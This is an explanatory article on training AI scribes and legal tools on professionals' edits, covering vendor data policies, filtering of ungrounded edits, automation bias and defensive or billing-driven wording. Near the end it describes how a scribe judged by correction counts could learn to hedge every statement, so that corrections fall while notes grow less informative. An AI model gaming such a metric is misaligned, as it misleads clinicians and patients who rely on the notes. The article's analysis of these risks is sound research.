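# Training AI on expert users' corrections, and whose judgment it learns

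## How a professional's correction reaches the model

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals now do part of their work by correcting AI drafts. Users correct a model whenever they change, reject or criticize its output during real work. Developers can train the next version of the model on these corrections, and it then picks up some of the correctors' knowledge and habits. Most of the evidence comes from legal document review and from AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from the audio of a medical visit for the clinician to edit and sign.

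Suppose a patient comes in with chest pain and the AI scribe's draft reads "chest pain due to acid reflux". The clinician changes this to "chest pain, probably reflux, cardiac cause not excluded" and signs the note. Sharp's *Clinician Onboarding* (2025), a Californian health system's slides for new users of the scribe Abridge, says that clinicians' edits to the AI-written section go directly to Abridge when they sign the final note. The vendor then removes whatever identifies the patient, pools the edit with edits from other hospitals, and trains a new version of the model on them. Months later, a doctor in another state records a visit about chest pain, and the draft includes a similar hedge. One edit would not be enough to cause this change. It happens because many clinicians softened many diagnoses, and the second doctor has no way of knowing who they were.

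Sharp's slides document only the first step in getting a professional's correction to the model. How many of the later steps happen depends on the vendor, the kind of feedback and, above all, where the vendor stores it.

### Kinds of feedback

An edit, a correction made by changing the draft's text, carries the most information because it records both the unwanted words and their replacement, but it doesn't include the reason for the change. The clinician who struck out "due to" may have thought the diagnosis premature, may hedge every diagnosis out of habit, or may have been worried about a lawsuit. A rejection carries less information because when a lawyer dismisses a suggested change to a contract, the developer learns that the suggestion failed but not what the lawyer would have accepted.

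Users of chat tools more often write a follow-up message, such as "shorter please, and leave out the family history." Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 26.5% of the messages, users tried again and gave some feedback on the previous answer, while 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, retries with feedback made up 83% of user messages. These users were members of the public rather than professionals at work, but the imbalance is large enough that a developer who learns only from what people type should expect to hear mostly about failures.

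Ratings take less effort to give. Sharp's clinicians can give a note a star rating and add a comment, and ChatGPT users can click a thumbs up or down and type in a text box. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and concluded that such features encourage quick, frequent, individual judgments of performance and discourage group feedback or discussion among users. This matters more for a profession than it might for the public, because colleagues work out professional norms with each other. These norms are the shared habits or standards of a profession, a specialty or a firm, such as how firmly to state a diagnosis.

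When a professional accepts a model's output unchanged, a developer can count that as approval, even though it is not a correction. This is the hardest signal to interpret. A clinician may sign a draft note unchanged because it is right, or because the error is too minor to fix while patients are waiting.

### Three places to store a correction

The chest-pain edit could affect only the notes of the clinician who made it. At Sharp, each Abridge user chooses concise or comprehensive notes, paragraphs or bullets, and a template for the physical exam, and these choices apply to every later note. *Memory is Here* (2026), from the legal AI company Harvey, describes a more flexible version for lawyers. A lawyer can tell the tool that a certain general counsel reads email on his phone and wants under 150 words, and the tool keeps this as a standing instruction. The lawyer can inspect, change or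 delete the instruction, and the tool cites it whenever it shapes an answer. In a design like this, the software sends the stored preference to the model with each new request, and the model itself doesn't change.

Spellbook, a contract tool, infers preferences instead. *Introducing Preference Learning in Spellbook Reviews* (Stevenson, 2025) announced an opt-in feature that learns from the suggestions a lawyer accepts or dismisses, then puts the issues that lawyer will probably act on at the top of the list. The name can be confusing because "preference learning" in machine learning means a way of training a model, explained below. Such a tool encodes the user's own judgment, including its faults.

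An organisation can also turn corrections into rules for its whole staff, such as a template or a playbook of approved positions. Harvey plans to add memory for shared projects and later for whole organisations. Someone then has to decide which corrections apply to everyone. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, describe how Cleveland Clinic made such decisions when it gave an AI scribe from Ambience Healthcare to more than 4,000 clinicians in four months. Clinicians raised problems through support channels and office hours, an advisory group gathered feedback on what each specialty needed, and a separate group reviewed the requests and set priorities. A cardiologist who dislikes the house style has to accept it, but can complain to a committee.

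The last place a correction can be stored is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. When all customers share one model, a change to the weights affects all of them. Nobody can find the chest-pain edit in the weights the way a lawyer can find an entry in a list of saved instructions, and no user can delete it. A hedge that suits a cardiologist in a litigious city can become the default for a rural family doctor without any committee having discussed it.

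Some firms want their own model weights, which falls between the last two cases. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026), Harvey is running proof-of-concept studies with law firms to train open models on how a practice group handles complex matters, including how it works with particular long-standing clients. The outlet doubts that firms have many real secrets to encode, since documents circulate and rivals learn from them. If the outlet is right, the sharper dispute may be inside the firm, over which partner's way of working counts as the firm's. Spellbook (2025) has taken the opposite approach, moving away from what it calls "global tuning" and towards learning preferences, which is also what it sells.

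### How training changes the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. For an AI scribe, one example might pair the transcript of a visit with the note the clinician signed. The model predicts the signed note piece by piece. When it gives a low probability to the word the clinician used, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that word more likely in similar contexts. Plain fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole signed note, so a line the clinician thought hard about counts no more than the boilerplate around it.

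Preference learning also uses the discarded draft. It raises the probability of the response people preferred and lowers that of the one they rejected, and an edit already provides both. Follow-up messages take more work to use. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its unsatisfactory answer based on what the user wrote next, then trained it to favour the rewrite over the original. They measured the shifts in probability against a frozen copy of the starting model.

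In training by reward, the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This requires no ideal answer for the model to copy. The grader is often a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of responses to predict which one they would rate higher. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on non-factual answers, together with extra labelled comparisons, to train reward models that reduced GPT-4's tendency to make things up.

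The score can also come from a checklist. Harvey trained Tenet, its legal model, on about 1,750 simulated assignments. Each had an expert rubric, with about 50 pass-or-fail points on average, and a separate model marked every attempt against it. Tenet therefore learned the judgment of whoever wrote and vetted the rubrics, along with the marking model's interpretation of them.

### Hired annotators and working users

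Those experts are annotators. A developer chooses them and tells them what to judge. Annotation can be slow and careful work. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) checked a set of simulated edits to clinical notes by giving 11 nurse practitioners a written guide and having three of them judge each example. The 75 judgments took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each.

A clinician who fixes a note between appointments has had no such guide and is not trying to teach anyone. The edit is for the patient's record, and sometimes for the bill. In its slides, Sharp invites clinicians to adjust the list of medical problems that Abridge predicts, to make the assessment more specific "for more accurate billing". Such a change may be entirely proper but still be a poor example of how to describe a patient.

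Working users also select themselves, since they decide whether to use a tool before they can correct it. At Cleveland Clinic, 85% of the trained clinicians in the main wave, many of them in primary care, used the scribe at least once. In the last wave, which covered complex specialties, 73% did. Even established users, those with at least 50 uses, turned it on for only 70% of eligible visits, and the other visits could produce no edits.

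Jin and colleagues argue that annotators judge isolated questions in unnatural settings, whereas users react to a real need, and that user feedback grows with use rather than with the labelling budget. This seems right for clinical notes, because no annotator was in the room with the patient. But the argument supports only the claim that users' corrections are informative. It does not address whether the people who supply them resemble the people who will receive the next model, and collecting more corrections does not help with that.

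### What vendors disclose about training

Microsoft gives the fullest account. According to an unofficial copy of the privacy white paper for its scribe, Dragon Copilot, Microsoft collects clinicians' changes and the signed note, and sends selected data, including corrections, to a research environment. It anonymises that data within 90 days and trains its models solely on the anonymised version. An unofficial copy of what appears to be an earlier version of the paper says more directly of clinicians' edits that "the changes are tracked and used to further finetune the AI models". The official *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* broadly supports this account, but in it Microsoft promises only to de-identify or pseudonymise data for model improvement. Someone who holds the key can trace pseudonymised data back to a person, which full anonymisation is supposed to make impossible.

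Microsoft says elsewhere that it anonymises notes partly by replacing sensitive terms with realistic substitutes, so that the notes stay readable. The clinician's phrasing can remain, and must if the model is to learn from it. The clinician's name is presumably removed, so better anonymisation makes it harder to find out later whose edits shaped the model. If a patient withdraws consent, Microsoft will delete the data it can still link to that person, but not the anonymised data it has already made.

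Abridge receives clinicians' edits, but its public terms leave open whether the model that drafts notes has learned from them. Its *Master Services Agreement* for US government customers prohibits training on customer data without the agency's written permission. De-identified data is an exception, and Abridge may use it to train models that serve only orders under the same agreement. Abridge may also pool this data with data from other sources and keep it indefinitely to improve the service. Ordinary hospitals sign other contracts. Abridge's public terms for individual clinicians license it to use their feedback for any purpose, but don't mention edits to notes or model training. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Taps Abridge to Train AI on Real Doctor Visits* relayed a Wall Street Journal report in June 2026 that Nvidia and Abridge are building a model for clinical conversations, but this concerns recordings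 of visits, not clinicians' edits.

Even less is documented about Ambience. Merlino and colleagues explain in detail how complaints reached the product team but do not mention whether edits train the model. Scribeberry, a smaller scribe vendor, states that no data its users submit is used to train any language model.

Most legal vendors also promise not to train on customers' data, in keeping with lawyers' duty of confidentiality. Harvey's *Privacy Center* (2026) rules out using customers' documents, queries or outputs to train models or improve products, and Harvey holds its AI suppliers to the same ban on training. Tenet was trained on synthetic data, public legal data and expert work, with no customer data. The studies with individual law firms appear to be an exception, and each firm presumably agreed to the use of its own material.

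Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* likewise exclude training generative models on users' prompts, but the company's terms differ between products. Thomson Reuters says that customers' content and prompts neither train nor improve its assistant CoCounsel. Its *Security information for CoCounsel Tax, Audit & Accounting* lists training and improvement separately, and allows content, prompts and outputs to be used to improve the product but not to train generative models. Improving a product can include rewriting the model's standing instructions or deciding which faults to fix first, so users' judgment can shape the product without changing the model's weights. A buyer should therefore ask about both training and improvement for each product. Microsoft trains on conversations in its consumer Copilot unless the user opts out, but promises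 that prompts and responses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, do not train foundation models.

Dragon Copilot is the best-documented case of professionals' corrections feeding a shared commercial model. OpenAI's use of ChatGPT feedback for GPT-4 is an older parallel, but that feedback came from the general public. The published evidence that such feedback improves a model comes from research. Jin and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on material derived from WildChat and outperformed their comparison methods at following instructions and suiting individual users. Average accuracy on reasoning tests also rose, from 26.5 to 31.8, but the "users" in that experiment were simulations that pointed out mistakes in mathematics solutions. Microsoft's white paper on Dragon Copilot describes storage and anonymisation in detail, but does not explain how the company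 picks the corrections worth learning from, or what it does when two clinicians change the same sentence in opposite directions.

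## Deciding which corrections can teach the model

A developer who receives thousands of edited notes could train on all of them, trusting the clinicians' judgment. Abridge's researchers once tried something close to this in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023). They trained an experimental note-writing model on 70 notes from seven physicians, which doctors and scribes had edited during ordinary work. Some of these edits were ideal teaching material. In one visit, the doctor asked about further chest pain and the patient said no, but the draft read only "chest pain". A user changed it to "Denies chest pain", which the model could have gotten right from the transcript alone.

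Many edits are ungrounded, meaning they rely on something only the user knew or judged. A grounded edit, like the one about chest pain, has support in the information the model received. In November 2026 Jeong and colleagues, who also have ties to Abridge, examined 30,000 real encounters from more than 50 specialties. They compared the AI scribe's draft of each assessment and plan, the part of a note that gives the diagnosis and next steps, with the version the clinician left. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one ungrounded edit.

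The 45% figure is rough. An automatic tagger flagged 57% of the notes, one author checked 20 notes by hand and confirmed 80%, and multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. With only 20 notes checked, sampling error alone would allow anything from about a third to about half, and even a third would be too many for a developer to ignore. The true share could also be higher, because the calculation removes the tagger's false alarms without adding back the ungrounded edits it missed.

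### Sorting the edits

A clinician rarely changes a note for only one reason. Someone who turns a paragraph into bullet points may also add a drug dose, and a developer might want to train the model on the added dose but not the bullets. Jeong and colleagues therefore split each edited text into "atomic" edits, the smallest changes that each have a single intent. Their tagger is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, with a long set of instructions. It receives the draft, the final text and the records the drafting model had. It must separate two changes if they differ in the kind of content, whether the records support them, or the apparent reason for them. Cutting "fever and cough" down to "fever" counts as one edit.

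The tagger then labels each edit as clinical or non-clinical. A clinical edit changes the medical content. It might correct an error, add something missing, cut an unimportant detail, replace "antibiotics" with "vancomycin", or make a statement more or less certain. A non-clinical edit changes only layout, grammar or wording. The tagger also labels each clinical edit as grounded or ungrounded. Finally, it labels every edit as global, if most clinicians would make it given the same draft and records, or personal, if it reflects one user's or one group's taste or habit.

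Labeling an edit "ungrounded" means only that the model could not have written it. The edit can still be correct, and may be the most important sentence in the note.

The hedge in the earlier chest-pain example is hard to sort. Adding "cardiac cause not excluded" is clearly a clinical edit. It is grounded if the doctor told the patient during the visit that she wanted to rule out heart trouble, and ungrounded if she only thought it. Whether it is personal depends on what her colleagues would have written, and the note doesn't record that. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that changes of certainty can be a matter of personal style even though they alter clinical content.

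### How an ungrounded edit teaches a model to invent

In an invented case, a woman taking a diuretic for blood pressure sees her doctor about leg cramps. The AI scribe drafts, "Leg cramps, possibly from diuretic. Check electrolytes." An hour later, a blood result arrives in a system the scribe can't access. It shows a potassium level of 2.9, which is clearly low. The doctor changes the note to "Leg cramps due to low potassium (2.9). Start supplement" and signs it. The signed note is true and better than the draft.

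The model rightly gives "2.9" a very low probability, because nobody mentioned a result during the visit. But fine-tuning on the signed note makes "2.9" more likely after a transcript like this one.

The result isn't in the model's input, so the model can't learn to look it up. It can only learn to associate the number with what is there, leg cramps and a diuretic. One such example has little effect, but thousands of them, with different complaints and values, teach the model that a good plan contains a specific lab result whether or not anyone has supplied one. The model then writes "potassium 3.1" in the draft for the next patient who has cramps and takes a diuretic, even though she has had no blood test.

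This error is hard to catch because the model learned from real patients what a believable number looks like. The doctor's original edit was correct, but it became harmful when someone paired it with an input that lacked the information behind it.

The fix is to restore the draft's wording in the training data, so that the model's target is again "Check electrolytes." The edit is still useful outside training, because if hundreds of clinicians are typing in lab values, the scribe probably needs a connection to the lab system. Once the input includes the lab results, the same edit is grounded and the model can safely learn from it.

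Anyone who knows more than the model can teach it to make things up, whether by editing its text or by writing their own. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on summaries that doctors had written themselves, those models also produced more statements that the records didn't support.

### What happened when the researchers filtered the edits

Real clinicians' edits are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them using MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified hospital records. They took 5,821 admissions and had three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) draft the part of the discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary the patient's real doctor had written, first in medical content and then in style. The facts added in the edits therefore come from real doctors. Nurse practitioners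 reviewed a sample of 25 edits and judged all of them reasonable.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on three versions of the edited summaries. One version kept every edit. Another reverted the ungrounded edits by deleting inserted text, restoring deleted text and swapping replaced words back. The strictest also reverted the personal edits. GPT-5.5 repaired any sentences this left broken, though skipping the repairs made little difference to the results.

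Two of their measures matter most here. MEDCON runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the medical concepts in a model's summary match those in the doctor's. The accuracy score, from a clinical rating scale called PDSQI-9, runs from 1 to 5 and measures how faithful the summary is to the patient's records.

Training on all the edits raised all three models' MEDCON scores, which measure how closely drafts resemble doctors' notes, but lowered their accuracy. Qwen's accuracy fell the most, from 3.39 to 1.94. Llama's fell from 2.92 to 1.95, and Gemma's, which was already low, fell from 2.32 to 2.14. A developer who checked only MEDCON would have missed the drop in accuracy.

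For Qwen, the researchers also tried reverting only a random subset of the ungrounded edits. The accuracy scores below are on the 5-point scale.

| Edits used to train Qwen | Match with doctors' content (MEDCON) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits reverted | 0.382 | 2.21 |
| 50% reverted | 0.372 | 2.40 |
| 75% reverted | 0.376 | 2.72 |
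| All detected ungrounded edits reverted | 0.371 | 3.32 |

With the full filter, Qwen kept over 90% of its improvement in content and regained nearly all of its accuracy. Its summaries were about 220 words long, twice the original model's 109, so it didn't regain accuracy by writing less. The ungrounded edits had apparently contributed almost nothing to the match with doctors' content while causing most of the loss in accuracy.

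Jeong and colleagues take the steady rise in accuracy as a sign that even an imperfect filter helps. That's a fair reading, but reverting three quarters of the ungrounded edits recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. A filter that misses the other quarter still leaves a model noticeably worse at sticking to the facts than it was before training.

Eight nurse practitioners then compared summaries from 10 admissions, judging only how well the patient's records supported them. In eight of the 10, they preferred the original Qwen, Gemma or Llama output to that of the model trained on all edits. With ungrounded edits filtered out of the training data, the trained model's summary was better than the original in three admissions, equal in six and worse in one. With personal edits reverted too, it was better in five, equal in one and worse in four. Ten admissions are enough to confirm that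 training on raw edits does serious harm, but too few to show which filter is better.

### How reliable the labels are

The choice of corrections depends on the tagger's labels, so the researchers compared them with those of human experts. The tagger matched nurse practitioners in 18 of 24 cases (75%) on whether an edit was clinical. It matched clinicians 75% to 80% of the time on whether an edit was grounded, depending on which model had written the draft. It matched the experts in only 13 of 25 cases (52%) on whether an edit was global or personal.

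The tagger did about as well as chance. The sample deliberately included many unusual combinations, such as non-clinical edits that most clinicians would make, so the tagger may do better on an ordinary mix. The nurse practitioners themselves were unanimous on only 16 of the 25.

This label matters most for whose judgment the model learns. The tagger has to judge which edits "most clinicians would make", so the label is a language model's guess about the majority opinion of a profession. Wrongly labeling an edit personal can remove a specialty's well-founded practice from the training data, while wrongly labeling one global can make one group's habit everyone's default. The experiment also gives some reason to think the filter discards useful edits. For Qwen and Llama, reverting the personal edits produced summaries that matched the doctors' content less well than reverting the ungrounded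 ones alone.

For a shared model, there is decent evidence for filtering out ungrounded edits, but not yet for filtering out personal ones. Edits that look personal might be more useful in an individual clinician's saved settings, where a wrong guess affects only one person. Jeong and colleagues leave this local adaptation to future work.

The choice of tagger also matters. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the two models agreed on whether to keep or revert an edit about 82% of the time under the filter for ungrounded edits. Qwen's accuracy ended at about 2.85 with Claude as the tagger, instead of 3.32. This was still far better than training on everything, but the gap is large for a choice that users would never hear about. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it was sorting edits it had produced itself.

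The experiment has other limits. It covers discharge summaries, which a model writes from earlier notes, whereas an AI scribe works from a conversation. Some records are probably missing from MIMIC-III, so the tagger may have labeled an edit ungrounded only because the supporting note was lost. Changes of certainty made up only about 1% of the simulated content operations, so the results provide very little evidence about hedges like the one in the chest-pain note, where professional habits differ.

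### When the clinician changes nothing

A developer also has to decide what to do with drafts that nobody changed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians made no edits to 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data. Counting all such notes as approvals would give the developer many examples without extra work.

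A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues suggests that this would be a mistake. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One draft attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. Only one doctor caught all four errors, while 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

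Even when a doctor edits a draft, the sentences left unchanged may still be wrong. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but at most 45% sent the draft as it was. So for every flawed draft, at least four of the 20 doctors changed something else and left the error in place. Fine-tuning on signed notes treats the unchanged sentences as correct anyway, and the method Yao and colleagues used is designed to make the model more likely to produce the words a user left alone.

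Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and check it too little. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that AI drafts invite it. Writing a note forces a clinician to decide what matters, whereas a fluent draft is easy to accept at a glance. Missing information is especially hard to notice because, as O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *For the record*, the reviewer has to recognise something that isn't on the page. Omissions were also the most common error in the Davis pilot, where physicians found them in 18% of the 356 drafts they rated. About 5% of the rated drafts had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody fixed it.

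Human review can still help. O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewing dictated notes is probably easier, since the reviewer mostly has to check whether the words are right. Clinicians may also be more careful with real patients than in a simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians nearly always needed to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them. But Raka and colleagues point out that review protects patients only if the reviewer is competent and actually reviews the work, and they say the published evidence on AI scribes establishes neither.

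Edit rates alone can't resolve this. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) distinguishes drafts that waste clinicians' time because they need heavy editing from poor drafts that reach patients without that editing. If edits fall month after month, the drafts may be getting better or the readers may be getting more tired.

The meaning of an unedited draft also depends a great deal on who left it unedited. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. An untouched note is decent evidence that the draft was good if the physician who signed it usually rewrites two thirds of a note, but very little evidence if that physician usually changes 2%. Self-reported correction rates vary widely too. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI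 scribes. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of their drafts, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

Trainees may be a particular concern. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found a few studies suggesting that resident doctors and non-specialists are more prone to accept AI output uncritically. Residents may also have the most to gain from doing so. Raka and colleagues cite a study of five academic health centres in which residents saved 94 minutes of record-keeping per eight scheduled hours, while the average adopter saved 13. If trainees learn the model's mistakes as normal practice, then when they later accept its drafts, they will seem to confirm that the model was right.

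An unused draft is just as hard to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare workers in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI's drafts. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. A developer who counted each unused draft as a rejection would mostly be counting unanswered messages.

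Better models could make all of this worse. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. If so, training on corrections will first remove the errors that clinicians notice. Clinicians will then check the cleaner-looking drafts less closely, and the errors that remain will disproportionately be the kind that people miss. Corrections will dwindle, just as they would if the model were making almost no errors.

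### What to log with each correction

Much of this uncertainty comes from how little developers record. The dashboard that Yao and colleagues used did not log keystrokes, so they had to reconstruct the edits by comparing the draft with the final text. In their example, "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". An alignment program can identify which words changed, but not the single reason for all the changes, which is that the patient refused the drug.

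A more useful log would let a developer tell apart the cases that look identical in the final text.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received when it wrote the draft | Whether an edit is grounded |
| Each change, in order and with its time | Which changes belong to one intent |
| Whether the user opened the draft, for how long, and how far they scrolled | Whether leaving it unchanged could mean approval |
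| What else the user opened, such as the transcript or lab results | Where a new fact came from, and whether the user checked the draft |
| A one-click reason for the change | Whether the user was fixing an error, adding outside knowledge or following a preference |

In the potassium example, the log would show that the doctor opened the lab result just before typing "2.9". That would be much better evidence that the edit was ungrounded than a language model's guess. The developer would also need to have kept the scribe's exact input, because the scribe might have gained access to lab results by the time anyone sorted the edits.

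The time a draft stays open is a cruder signal, because a draft can sit open while the doctor talks to the patient, and a short note takes little time to read properly. But nobody reads a 900-word note in four seconds, so a developer can safely refuse to count a signature made that quickly as approval. The sensible default is to leave unedited drafts out of the training data unless the log gives some reason to believe the clinician read them. Hospitals can use the same records to check whether clinicians are becoming less attentive, and Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes over time.

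Asking clinicians for reasons takes time. The error survey in the Davis pilot took a median of 38 seconds per note. At 25 visits a day, the survey would take about 16 minutes, more than the 13 minutes that the average adopter saved in the study Raka and colleagues cite. Most of the Davis physicians also rated fewer notes than the 20 they had agreed to, despite regular reminders. Asking for a single click on a sample of edits is more realistic, with options such as "the draft was wrong", "it left out something we discussed", "I knew this from elsewhere" and "I prefer it this way".

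This should work well for outside knowledge, since clinicians generally know whether a fact came from the visit or from a phone call afterwards. Preferences are harder because people don't always recognise their habits as habits. For example, a cardiologist who hedges every diagnosis may well click "the draft was wrong" after adding a hedge to a draft.

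## The professional norms that clinicians' edits carry

A cardiologist who hedges every diagnosis may be right to call an unhedged draft an error. Many professional norms exist for good reasons, and an edit can both follow a norm and improve the note. Suppose a spine surgeon adds "no relief after 12 weeks of physical therapy" to a draft. The addition is true and useful to the next doctor. It also helps the patient get an operation and the surgeon get paid, because the insurer covers the operation only after other treatment has failed. If the operation goes badly, it is evidence that the surgeon didn't rush. The edit looks the same whichever of these reasons the surgeon had in mind.

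### What clinicians change, and why they say they do

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have studied such edits by reading them and asking clinicians about them. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the AI drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians from 33 specialties. They grouped the changes into 713 edit units, each the shortest run of whole sentences that contained a change. Eight researchers then labeled each unit with every category that applied, out of 11. Tests, procedures and other orders came up in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 29 units, or 4.1%, changed how certain a statement sounded, for example by turning "due to" into "likely due to".

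Some of the edits clearly followed the norms of a specialty. Neurologists added how symptoms had developed and which part of the nervous system they pointed to, while hand surgeons replaced general descriptions with measurements for each finger.

Even these labels were hard to apply consistently. Inter-rater reliability, which measures how far independent judges agree, was 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Guo and colleagues labeled only what had changed. They say they can't determine from the text why a clinician made an edit, or whether it reflects personal style, local norms or attitude to risk.

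The same group therefore interviewed 30 users of Abridge's AI scribe, half in primary care and half in subspecialties, about why they edited its drafts (*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-five cited billing codes, legal protection or the need to match a statement to the evidence. The same number wanted more precision for their specialty, and 26 wanted notes that looked professional and were quick to read. Only 17 mentioned fixing factual mistakes, such as a draft that gave a patient her husband's transplant history.

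Although 25 of 30 clinicians named coding, legal or evidentiary reasons, this is compatible with only 4.1% of edits changing certainty, because the first figure is a share of clinicians and the second a share of edits. The sampled notes contained about 3.6 edit units each, so a clinician who edits 50 notes at that rate makes about 180 edits, roughly seven of which change certainty. Every clinician in the hospital could therefore truthfully report hedging for legal reasons even if some 96% of their edits were about something else.

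The two studies also define their categories differently. In the content analysis, the certainty label covers only how confident a statement sounds, whereas the interview category also includes billing details, proof for insurers and a record of the doctor's reasoning. In the content analysis, the spine surgeon's sentence about physical therapy would probably count as treatment or medical history, because that is what it describes. Edits that reflect billing and legal norms are therefore scattered through the large "clinical" categories, and neither study measures what share of all edits they make up.

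The interviews probably overstate how prominent these motives are in clinicians' minds. The interviewers showed participants sample edits, including changes of certainty, and asked them to explain the reasons. Most participants were frequent users who had volunteered, and two also co-wrote the paper.

### "Low suspicion for lupus"

One subspecialist had learned early on to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", and called this "medico-legal protection in case it turns out differently". Lupus is an autoimmune disease that can take years to become obvious, and its early symptoms, such as tiredness and joint pain, have many other causes.

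The edit could accurately reflect the doctor's uncertainty. After one visit and a few blood tests, a doctor may think lupus very unlikely without knowing that the patient doesn't have it. Another doctor who reads "low suspicion" will think of lupus again if a rash appears, but might not after reading "it's not lupus". Other interviewees complained that the AI had turned their own "possibly" into a definite statement, so putting the word back only restores what they said. The content analysis also includes changes of certainty that followed the evidence. In one note, a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the muscles and skin, became a suspected drug reaction after a negative test panel.

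The edit could also be defensive practice, with wording that has little to do with the patient. A defensive doctor would write "low suspicion" both for someone with a few odd symptoms and for someone who almost certainly doesn't have lupus, because only a firm statement that the patient doesn't have it could cause trouble later. According to Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, the physician who signs an AI-generated note carries the liability in nearly every scenario, while vendors' contracts typically limit the vendors' liability. Needless hedges also do harm, but mostly to other people. A patient may read the note at home and worry, or a later doctor may order tests for something the first doctor had already ruled out.

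The subspecialist's explanation suggests that the hedge is defensive, but a phrase that doctors adopt for legal reasons may also be more accurate. The recording of the visit is better evidence. If the doctor said "I doubt it's lupus, but let's repeat the test", the hedge belongs in the note. If the doctor said "you don't have lupus", the hedge may well be defensive, although doctors also simplify things to reassure patients.

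Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand edits like this one. Preference learning would make "low suspicion for" more likely and "it's not" less likely. What else the model learns depends on whether the hedges correlate with anything in its input. If doctors add hedges only when they sounded unsure during the visit, the model can learn to do the same. If they hedge regardless, a hedge is the best prediction for every transcript, so the model learns never to rule anything out.

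In an invented example, doctors have considered lupus in 1,000 patients. For half of them the question is still open, and 5% of these patients turn out to have lupus. The doctors have firmly excluded it in the other half, but 0.1% of those patients turn out to have it anyway. If doctors write "low suspicion" only in the open cases, a reader can take it to mean a risk of about 5%. If the model writes it for everyone, each note is still literally true, but the average risk behind the phrase falls to about 2.5%, and the reader can't tell which patients are fifty times more likely than others to have lupus.

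A developer could teach a model to hedge too much even if every doctor hedged carefully. A doctor who agrees with "it's not lupus" leaves it unchanged, so if the developer trains only on changed sentences, the training data will include many denials that doctors softened and none that they accepted. Adding unchanged sentences would help, provided there is some evidence that the doctor read them.

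Some of the Irvine clinicians wanted cautious wording by default, and one expected to make "fewer corrections" as a result. Another wanted the wording to be more or less certain depending on the strength of the evidence, which is better but harder to build. A vendor that judges its scribe by the number of corrections will be tempted to have it hedge everything. Clinicians have a legal reason to add a missing hedge and much less reason to delete a needless one, so corrections would fall even as the notes became less informative.

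### Edits that serve the bill

American insurers often pay doctors by the visit, and they pay more for visits with higher billing codes. Codes for office visits go up to level 5, and the note has to justify the level. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme for older people, the government pays insurers more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. As Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) explain in *Policy brief*, fuller notes can bring in more money under both systems, although in Medicare Advantage it goes to the insurer first.

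The Irvine clinicians spoke openly about writing notes with billing and hospital statistics in mind, which isn't improper if the details are true. One who treats cancer said that notes on consent needed far more detail than anyone naturally says to a patient, "just to be able to bill". Another said that time spent discussing treatments the patient doesn't get still counts towards the bill. A third recorded how ill patients were partly so that the hospital's expected death rate, which reviewers compare with the actual one, would be accurate.

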